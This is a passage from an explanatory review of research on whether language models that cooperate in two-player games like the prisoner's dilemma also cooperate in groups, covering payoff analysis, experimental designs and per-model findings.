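# Whether language models that cooperate in two-player games also cooperate in groups

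## The games and the question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly work as agents, which are programs that buy, schedule, negotiate or write code for a person or a company. These agents meet other agents, whose owners may have different goals. To learn how models behave when interests partly conflict, researchers have them play games that economists and psychologists use to study human cooperation. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which language models are "surprisingly cooperative", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

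The evidence on whether language models cooperate comes largely from pairs. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) notes that earlier studies dealt mainly with two-player interactions or with a single game. But agents that act for people may also have to cooperate in groups. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lists budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources as settings where agents act for people, and any of these can involve many parties. Whether cooperation in pairs is good evidence of cooperation in groups depends on how much the two situations have in common.

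### The prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The smallest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners.

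Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a set of tests for cooperation among language models, use these payoffs (the row player's points come first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about points does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. Two players who both reason this way earn 1 point each, although they would have earned 2 each if both had cooperated.

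A two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, whatever their exact values. T (the temptation) is what a lone defector gets, R (the reward) is what each player gets for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) is what each gets for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is what a lone cooperator gets. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

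Here, "cooperate" is the name of a move and implies nothing about motive. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) likewise caution in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* that a model's play can resemble contributing to a shared goal without reflecting genuine intention.

### What repetition changes

In a single-round game, neither player can respond to the other's move. Players can respond in a repeated game, because they meet the same player for several rounds and can see past moves. Each can then treat the other based on how the other treated it, which biologists and economists call *direct reciprocity*.

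The harshest version is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. Whether two players can both stick to this strategy depends on the *continuation probability* δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. A player whose partner plays grim trigger has to decide whether to keep cooperating.

If it cooperates throughout, it expects 2 points now, 2 more with probability δ, 2 more with probability δ², and so on:

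2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ)

If it defects now, it takes 3 points once. From the next round on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and each later round brings 1:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. In the general notation the condition reads

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2.

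The numerator is the one-off gain from defecting, and the denominator is the gap between the temptation payoff and the punishment payoff that follows. A continuation probability of one half means an expected length of only two rounds. Tewolde and colleagues set the probability at 0.8 in their main experiments, where steady cooperation yields a total of 10 points and defecting at once yields 7.

Repetition makes cooperation stable but not inevitable. If both players intend to defect in every round, neither gains by cooperating alone, so permanent defection is also an equilibrium. A player who understands why grim trigger works still has to expect the other player to cooperate.

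The argument also fails if the players know which round is last. If both know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, both defect in round ten, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This is called *backward induction*. Flood and Dresher's players did not behave that way, and John Nash, who commented on a draft of their report, thought it unrealistic to expect people to reason backwards through a hundred moves. He also saw that grim trigger is an equilibrium if the game's length is indefinite.

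### The public goods game

The standard group counterpart is the *public goods game*. Each player holds some money and decides whether to put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all players, including those who didn't contribute. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player has 1 point and the multiplier is 1.5. Every player therefore receives half a point (1.5 / 3) for each contributor, and those who didn't contribute also keep their own point.

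| Contributors | A contributor ends with | A non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |

A player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back. Economists call that fraction the *marginal per-capita return*, which is the multiplier divided by the number of players (here 1.5 / 3 = 0.5). Because it is below 1, a contributor loses half a point whatever the other two do, so keeping the point strictly dominates. Each contribution still raises the group total by half a point, since the multiplier is above 1. Taking the benefit of others' contributions without contributing is *free-riding*, and a lone free-rider gets 2 points, the highest payoff in the game.

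The temptation to withhold contributions varies a lot between studies of public goods games. In their three-player version, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues let players contribute 10 points or nothing and tried multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. A player who contributes loses a net 6.3 points at the lowest multiplier and 0.3 at the highest. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) describes a ten-player game with a multiplier of 3, so each point contributed returns 0.3 to its giver. Players can contribute any share of their current wealth, and they carry their winnings into the next round. Comparing cooperation rates across these games means little unless the returns are reported too.

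*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) summarises older research showing that people typically cooperate at a fairly high level at the start of repeated public goods games, then cooperate less over the rounds. A model that cooperates fully throughout would therefore be more cooperative than people typically are.

### Four other games

In a *common-pool resource game*, players harvest from a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows only if they leave enough of it. Each player gains by taking more now, but if all do so, the stock collapses. This over-use of a resource for individual gain is called the tragedy of the commons. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* describes it as being at the root of the difficulty with climate policy.

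In the *collective-risk dilemma*, a group tries to avert a loss. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game with human players. Six people start with €40 each and pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of €120, there is a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance, depending on the session, that they lose the money they have kept. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90 per cent only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

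In 2026, Huynh and colleagues had six models play the game with these amounts and worked out how the incentives depend on p, the probability of catastrophe if the target is missed. Splitting the target equally leaves each player with 20 units for certain, while if nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 40 × (1 − p). The group therefore benefits from reaching the target only when p exceeds one half. When it does, a player whose contribution is needed to reach the target can lose by withholding it, so the game is partly a coordination problem.

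A *stag hunt* is a coordination game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. The course text *Social Dilemmas* ranks the outcomes for one hunter from best to worst: hunting the stag together, catching a rabbit while the other waits for the stag, each catching a rabbit, and waiting for the stag alone. Cooperating is the best move if the other player cooperates, so the obstacle is doubt about whether they will. The game therefore tests a model's trust or foresight, but not whether it resists the temptation to exploit a cooperative partner.

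In the *donor game*, as described in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, a donor decides whether to pay a cost c so that a recipient gets a larger benefit b. Two players who each act as donor to the other, with c = 1 and b = 2, are playing the prisoner's dilemma above with one point subtracted from every payoff. But researchers mostly use the donor game where partners change, so the recipient will probably never be able to return the favour. Cooperation then has to rest on *indirect reciprocity*, which means treating a partner according to how it treated others. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity requires an individual's memory of its own dealings with a partner, while indirect reciprocity requires the group's collective memory of everyone's dealings.

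### From a pair to a group

A real group differs from the typical two-player test in how many players there are, whether partners stay the same, what players know about the number of rounds, and whether they can talk to each other.

In a larger group, each player has less control over any one of the others. In a pair, a player who stops cooperating punishes only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, the same response also harms those who contributed. Adding players usually changes the payoffs as well, which makes clean comparisons difficult. With the multiplier fixed at 1.5, the marginal per-capita return falls from 0.75 with two players to 0.5 with three and 0.15 with ten. The many-player prisoner's dilemma in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives a cooperator 3 points for each other player who cooperates, and a defector 5 points for each plus 1. Defecting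 therefore gains 3 points against one cooperator and 7 against three. If models cooperate less in the larger group, the cause may be the number of players or the larger gain from defecting.

Direct reciprocity depends on playing with the same partners repeatedly, as players do in the usual repeated game. In an office, a market or an online platform, partners change. Tewolde and colleagues tested models both with the same co-players every round and with new, randomly chosen co-players whose past play the models could see. They found far less cooperation when the co-players changed.

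The horizon matters because of backward induction, and real groups seldom have a fixed last round. Studies handle it differently. In the 2025 public goods experiments of Huynh and colleagues, the players know from the start that there will be ten rounds, and the prompts in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* state how many rounds remain. Tewolde and colleagues tell players there is an 80 per cent chance of a further round, but they always run fifteen rounds and give the later ones less weight in the score, in line with the chance of reaching them. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* tests the effect of the horizon more directly by comparing a certain and an uncertain one in the same experiment.

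Messages that are free to send and not binding are called *cheap talk*. In theory, they cannot resolve a social dilemma, because a player who promises to cooperate still gets a higher payoff by defecting. However, *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports from earlier research that communication is one of the strongest known supports of cooperation among people. Language models learned from text that people wrote, so theory alone cannot settle how talk will affect them. Many of the two-player tests don't let players communicate.

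### How a model plays

A language model takes in and returns text, so researchers have to describe the game in writing and convert the model's reply into a move. Most of these studies do this in much the same way as FAIRGAME, software that Huynh and colleagues extended from pairs to groups of three. For each player, the program fills in a template with the rules, the payoffs, the current round number and everyone's past moves. It sends this prompt to the model and extracts a move from the reply. Once every player has moved, it calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the history and starts the next round.

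The model's only memory of the game is what the prompt contains, and the experimenter chooses how many past rounds to include. Tewolde and colleagues show the model the last three rounds in their main experiments. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results for histories of zero to 80 rounds.

The experimenter also chooses the prompt's wording. Tewolde and colleagues call the moves A0 and A1, leave out the game's name so that the model cannot recite a familiar answer, and instruct it to maximise its own total points. The model gives a percentage for each move, and the program uses those percentages to draw a move at random. The main prompt in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk study is much less neutral. It calls the pot a "climate account", says that the group "must" reach the target, hints twice at an equal split and never states the player's objective. The many-player prompt in *Communication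 Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tells the model to maximise its score but adds that "building trust and reputation is crucial for sustained cooperation", so a model that cooperates may only be following that hint.

Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought first. Researchers can get something similar from an ordinary model by asking it to think step by step, but the two kinds of model are trained differently and may play the games differently.

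An experiment must also specify who the other players are. In *self-play*, every player is a copy of one model. This is inexpensive to run, and the results are easy to interpret up to a point. If six copies in the collective-risk game each pay 2 units in each of ten rounds, they hit the target of 120 exactly. The record of play would be the same whether they responded sensibly to the risk and to one another or followed a fixed rule of paying 2 whatever happened.

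*Mixed groups*, whose players run on different models or follow different strategies, can separate the two. Huynh, Pham and colleagues put one model in a group with five scripted players who never contribute. The group then cannot reach the target, so any unit the model contributes is wasted. They also divide the six places between two models, in every split from one and five to five and one, while Tewolde and colleagues test all combinations of their six models. Researchers can use the payoffs from such groups to simulate *selection by payoff*, in which models or strategies that earn more become more common. This gives a rough idea of what would happen if users kept switching to whichever agent did best.

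### Three positions

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* argues that cooperation carries over, so a model's behavior in simple games predicts its behavior in a team. A second position is that adding players breaks cooperation, because free-riding becomes more tempting and harder to punish. A third is that two-player scores measure only a model's response to one prompt, one kind of partner and one table of payoffs, not a stable trait. These positions are partly interpretations of the findings rather than declared schools of thought, and the same experiment can support more than one.

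## What models do in two-player prisoner's dilemmas

All three positions start from experiments in which a language model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one partner. Researchers often summarize the results as a cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which the model cooperated. That rate combines three behaviors. A model *opens* with cooperation if it cooperates in the first round, before seeing any of its partner's moves. It *returns* cooperation if it keeps cooperating with a partner who cooperates. It *forgives* if it cooperates again after its partner has defected.

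A player can open with cooperation and return it without ever forgiving a defection, as grim trigger does. Against a partner who never defects, grim trigger cooperates 100 per cent of the time, the same as a player who cooperates unconditionally. Against a partner who defects in the first of a hundred rounds and cooperates in the other 99, grim trigger's cooperation rate is 1 per cent, while the unconditional cooperator's is still 100 per cent. A cooperation rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the partner played.

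Four other fixed strategies come up often in this research. *Tit-for-tat* opens with cooperation and then copies its partner's last move. *Generous tit-for-tat* does the same but sometimes cooperates after its partner defects. *Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs, and otherwise switches. *Forgiver* defects after a round in which only its partner defected, and otherwise cooperates.

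### Measuring the three separately

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, come closest to separately measuring whether models open with cooperation, return it and forgive defection. In their prompt, they call the moves L and R and say that the interaction lasts "several rounds". Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers tell the model that the final reward is its total points, but they don't tell it to maximise that total.

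In most experiments, models play whole games. Pal and colleagues instead described one possible outcome of the previous round and asked the model for its next move. They did this 50 times for each of the four outcomes, and also asked for a first-round move 50 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
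|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | always | always | never | always | always |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 of 50 | always | never | 1 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | always | always | never | never | never |
| GPT-5 | always | always | never | 27 of 50 | always |
| Llama 3.3 70B | always | always | 13 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The models differ mainly in what they do after a defection. Every model kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, and only Gemini sometimes defected in the first round.

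If the models played a real game the way they answered these prompts, and their partner defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4o would never cooperate again. Gemini would retaliate and then have only a 1 in 50 chance of returning to cooperation in each later round. Claude would defect for one round and then resume cooperating. GPT-5 would also defect for one round, then have a roughly even chance of resuming cooperation in each later round. Llama would not respond to about a quarter of such defections.

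A partner who never stops defecting is a harder test. Claude cooperates in round one, defects in round two because the partner exploited it, cooperates in round three because both players defected, and so on. The partner collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3 points a round, which is exactly what steady mutual cooperation pays. Claude averages half a point. If the game goes on for ever, the defector does no better than a cooperator would. If each further round comes only with probability δ, the defector expects

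5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + … = (5 + δ) / (1 − δ²)

and a steady cooperator expects 3 / (1 − δ), which equals (3 + 3δ) / (1 − δ²). The defector's total is larger whenever 2 > 2δ, that is, whenever there is any chance at all that the game will stop. This is why Claude's strategy is a Nash equilibrium in an endless game and in no other. GPT-5's answers leave it open to the same treatment. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round, Pal and colleagues found that only the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama were still equilibria.

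They then told the models how likely the game was to stop after each round, trying 1, 10, 20 and 50 per cent. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2, so a 50 per cent chance of stopping is the borderline case. As the chance of stopping rose, Gemini opened with cooperation and returned it less often, and GPT-5 forgave less often. Both changes are in the direction theory predicts. Claude's answers stayed the same even at 50 per cent. Llama played grim trigger at all four values, so it lost its earlier leniency as soon as the prompt mentioned stopping.

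Pal and colleagues also had the models play full ten-round games in all fifteen pairings, including each model against itself. When told the game would last "at least" ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four cooperated in all ten. Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does, so it requires no backward induction or theory about the partner. Four of the five models therefore passed up a certain gain. We can't tell from the moves alone whether this reflects a disposition to cooperate or a failure to work out that the last round is different.

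Adding a sentence to the prompt could change the results much more. With "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini switched to defecting almost always, Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 played a variant of win-stay, lose-shift. With an instruction to keep the other player's welfare in mind, all five moved close to Forgiver. The cooperative results in the table come from a prompt that gave the models no goal. In many other experiments, the prompt includes an instruction to maximise points, so their cooperation rates are not directly comparable.

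A model's choices also depend on how much of the game's history the prompt includes. When the prompt showed the last two rounds instead of one, Claude defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before. It had looked more forgiving when the prompt showed only the last round.

Finally, Pal and colleagues calculated how the five inferred strategies would do against one another in fifteen versions of the game. Claude's strategy came first in twelve. But nearly all the strategies start by cooperating and reciprocate cooperation, and the arithmetic above suggests that Claude's would do much worse among persistent defectors.

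### Results on older models

The best-known findings in this field come from models that their developers have since replaced, but those findings still shape the claim that language models cooperate.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play two-player games in which each player chooses between two moves, and told the models in the prompt that each game would last ten rounds. They ran 1,224 matches across 144 games. The version published in 2025 also includes Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each model's score was its points as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family, and did better only in games where one outcome is best for both players.

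A model can earn a high score of this kind without cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues examined most closely, the payoffs are 10, 8, 5 and 0. Over ten rounds, mutual cooperation earns a model 80 of a possible 100 points, while defecting every time against a partner that always cooperates earns all 100.

GPT-4 never defected against a copy of itself or against a scripted player who always cooperated. When a scripted player defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Akata and colleagues call this behavior unforgiving and selfish. "Unforgiving" is accurate, but a selfish player would have defected against the player who always cooperated and scored 100 points, whereas GPT-4 cooperated and scored 80.

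GPT-4 may not have been defecting to punish the other player. The scripted player kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned GPT-4 90 points, while forgiving straight away would have earned it 72. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 beforehand that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. The 2023 preprint reports that GPT-4 began cooperating again in round three when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. Changing the names of the moves, their order or the units of payment made little difference to its refusal to forgive.

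A model's opening move can reveal little about how it plays later. The published scores imply that Claude 2 cooperated in the first round. It then defected in the other nine, against a partner who never defected. Llama 2 cooperated in every round against every player, including one who always defected.

GPT-4 returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but had trouble settling into a shared convention in the Battle of the Sexes, which Akata and colleagues also tested. In this game, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If they match, the player who prefers that activity earns 10 points and the other earns 7. If they don't, both earn nothing. People often solve the repeated game by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite against a partner who alternated, so the two matched only half the time. That is worth 50 points to GPT-4 over ten rounds,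 while alternating with its partner would have been worth 85. GPT-4 coordinated better when the prompt first asked it to predict the partner's move.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used much longer games. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each played 100 games of 100 rounds against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability, ranging from 0 to 1. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible in the long run. To check that the models understood the game, Fontana and colleagues asked them questions about the rules and the record of play, and the models mostly answered 80 to 100 per cent of them correctly.

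Fontana and colleagues also found that the amount of game history in the prompt could change whether Llama 2 cooperated. Shown the whole history of a game against a partner who always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, then drifted back to full cooperation after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, and the researchers used that ten-round window for the rest of the study.

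When the partner defected in fewer than about 30 per cent of rounds, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave defections, and Llama 2 especially came close to cooperating unconditionally. Llama 3 cooperated almost always if the partner cooperated every time, but otherwise in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3 as exploitative, but it rarely defected against partners who always cooperated, and they are the easiest to exploit. Their comparison with known strategies indicates that its play better fits grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner first defects and then always defects. In a 100-round game against a partner who defects at random in one round out of ten, a grim-trigger player will cooperate for about ten rounds on average and defect for the other ninety.

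The title's comparison with people needs some care because the models and the people mostly faced different kinds of partners. Fontana and colleagues took their human baseline from earlier experiments, in which people mostly played other people. The models played random partners, whose moves didn't depend on what the model did. Against such a partner, defecting in every round earns the most, and forgiving a defection can't make the partner more likely to cooperate. The study therefore shows that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave when they had nothing to gain by it, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would treat a partner who responds to their moves.

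### Strategies that models write in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in plain English, which GPT-4o then turned into computer code. They asked each model for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies with each of three styles of prompt. One style described the game directly, one had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and one disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation.

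The strategies then competed in an evolutionary simulation. It starts with twelve players, four for each instruction. Each player plays every other player for 1,000 rounds, using a strategy drawn at random for each match from the 25 for its instruction. The simulation then copies one player, with higher earners more likely to be chosen, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until all twelve players share one instruction. If the instruction made no difference to earnings, each instruction's players would take over in a third of the runs.

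Willis and colleagues found that the aggressive type usually took over less often than that. They also found that neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones, cooperating with each other in about 99 per cent of rounds. This is perhaps their best evidence that the models lean towards cooperation, because nobody had asked for the neutral strategies to be cooperative.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) covers four Chinese models. The table gives the percentage of runs using the direct prompt in which the aggressive type took over. "Noise" means each move had a 10 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite. In the last two columns, eight of the twelve players start as aggressive.

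| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If the instruction made no difference* | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 24 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 36 | 63 |
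| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 42 | 37 | 75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 44 | 19 | 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 28 | 17 | 59 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 35 | 45 | 72 |

Without noise, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resist aggressive takeover better than the older ones, most clearly when aggressive players start in the majority. From that start, the share of runs in which aggressive players take over falls from 66 to 22 per cent for OpenAI and from 36 to 12 per cent for Anthropic. When the prompt asks for self-criticism, the newer Claude model does worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with takeovers in 59 per cent of runs from a majority start, compared with 50 per cent. Its rewritten aggressive strategies earn nearly as much as its cooperative ones. GPT-5.4 Mini still improves on GPT-4o with this prompt, at 28 per cent compared with 49.

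Noise helps the aggressive type in every case in the table except GPT-4o with an aggressive majority. For three of the Chinese models, it lifts that type above a third of runs even from an equal start. This is probably because most of the cooperative strategies resemble tit-for-tat, so an accidental defection sets off retaliation. Willis and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies earned 2.99 points a round with one another without noise and 2.07 with it.

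These percentages measure how well a model's aggressive strategies score in the simulation, not the model's own willingness to cooperate. The models wrote aggressive strategies because the prompt asked for them. Qwen3-Max is the clearest case. It wrote the bluntest aggressive strategies of the ten models, which never cooperated in games without noise. They scored about 1 point a round against everyone, while its cooperative strategies scored 3 with each other. The aggressive type therefore almost never took over, and Qwen had the most cooperative result.

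Zúñiga Bolívar also reports the main result as a count: the cooperative type won more runs than either rival in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt. A first version counted nine because two sets of Gemini strategies were incomplete. The count is fragile because cooperative and neutral strategies play so similarly that which of the two wins is often close to chance. One of the two exceptions was decided by 4 runs out of 500. In the Chinese study, the cooperative type won in six of twelve combinations. When Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model convert a tenth of the strategies into code, the count rose from six to nine. Every change of winner was between cooperative and neutral. The aggressive type didn't win any combination with either converter, and that result is much more reliable.

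The choice of converter also matters when comparing companies. In the study of Western models, each company's model coded its own strategies, so a difference between companies might come from coding ability. GPT-5.4 Mini coded all the Chinese models' strategies. Willis and colleagues had already used one model to code everything, although *Not a Monolith* presents this approach as a departure from earlier work.

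With that confound removed, four of the six pairs of Chinese models still differed significantly in how often the aggressive type took over. The figures were 9 per cent for DeepSeek, 8 for GLM, 2 for Kimi and 1 for Qwen. The average for the four Chinese models was 5 per cent, the same as for the four Western ones, so on this measure a model's company is a better predictor than its country. But the significance tests account only for chance in the simulation. Each model wrote just one set of strategies for each prompt, and a second set might have done better or worse. Differences between prompts were also larger than those between companies. GLM's figure rose from 8 per cent with the direct prompt to 23 per cent after self-criticism.

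### A conclusion about groups from a test of pairs

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, open by discussing the role of language models in "multi-party settings", but their experiment uses only a two-player prisoner's dilemma. They reasonably hope that the results will serve as a foundation for studying more complex social environments, but the experiment doesn't test this. Many readers also generalize from pairs to groups without noticing that they are doing so.

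In the test, language models play against 240 classical strategies, in games that either last 50 rounds or have a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. Singh and colleagues report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies. They measure success partly by counting wins, which is an odd way to measure cooperation. Tit-for-tat, for example, can never outscore its opponent within a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It does well in tournaments by earning steady, moderate totals with many partners.

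In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues had the opponent change strategy in the middle of the game, for instance from cooperating to defecting. This is a useful test of whether a model responds to its partner's current behavior or sticks to a habit. But the results are hard to use, because they don't name the models, compare them with only ten people, and contradict themselves about the outcome. In the abstract, the models match or beat people at adapting, but in the list of contributions they do worse. The best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adapt and people took 5.4, which supports the abstract. They also write that people cooperated more after the switch, but their figures are 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model.

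### How much depends on the model

The studies differ in what they can tell us about each meaning of cooperation.

| Study | Models | Opening | Returning | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 | Only implied by the scores | Yes, with a scripted cooperator | Yes, after a single defection |
| Fontana and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 | Combined with returning, as "not the first to defect" | Yes, with a partner who always cooperates | Yes, with random partners |
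| Willis and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Described, without figures | Average rates for instructed strategies | Only indirectly, through noise |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Western models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Average rates for instructed strategies | Only indirectly, through noise |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 | No | Average rates for instructed strategies | Only indirectly, through noise |
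| Singh and colleagues | Not named | Defined, no figures by model | Cooperation over time | Defined, no figures by model |
| Pal and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agreement is strongest on the first move. When the prompt describes a repeated game and doesn't push the model towards winning, nearly every model starts by cooperating, even though recent models tend to defect when the game has only one round. Most also keep cooperating as long as their partner does, though Claude 2 is the main exception among the models described here. Two copies of the same model will therefore usually cooperate throughout, without either having to forgive a defection. This accounts for many of the high cooperation rates in this literature.

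Models differ in whether they forgive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o don't forgive unless the prompt gives them a reason to. Claude Sonnet 4 forgives after one round of retaliation, and Llama 3.3's forgiveness depends on whether the prompt mentions that the game may stop. Models from the same developer can also differ. Llama 2 and Llama 3 behaved very differently in the same test, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models don't always cooperate more. GPT-5 forgives more readily than GPT-4o, but it was also the only model to defect in a known last round.

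Forgiveness is the behaviour that matters most for groups, because more players mean more chances that somebody defects, deliberately or by accident. It also varies most between models and prompts in the two-player results. None of these experiments includes a third player or lets the players talk. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the cooperative outcomes would persist in games with more players, or whether they are an artefact of the symmetric two-player game.

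## The case that cooperation carries over to groups

The two-player results would be a good guide to groups if they reflected a lasting trait of the model rather than just its response to one kind of game. Developers train chat models to be helpful and considerate in general, not to play prisoner's dilemmas. If this training gives a model a general tendency to cooperate, it should cooperate wherever helping others means giving something up, whether it faces one other player or nine. Models that cooperate most in one game should also be among the most cooperative in other games, and game scores should predict how well a model works in a team.

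Few researchers defend every part of this case. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, write that training data typically makes language models cooperative by default, but that competition may change this. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* makes the boldest claim, that a cooperative disposition is a measurable property of a model, distinct from its general ability. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, also describe stable social tendencies, but find selfish models as well as altruistic ones.

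Other findings are consistent with the argument but don't establish it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of Llama with altered alignment training played differently in a group from the originals. Training therefore seems to affect group play, but it could do so without making models cooperative in every setting.

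### Societies of copies

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which their developers have since replaced. Twelve copies of one model play the donor game for twelve rounds. Each copy starts with 10 units and is prompted to finish with as many as possible. In every round, the program pairs the players and makes one of each pair the donor. The donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Players alternate between the two roles. They don't know how many rounds there will be, so they can't reason backwards from the last one.

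The donor sees whom the recipient gave to in the previous round and what share of its resources it gave. The donor also sees what that other player gave in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. The donor can therefore tell a player who is stingy with everyone from one who gave little to a stingy player.

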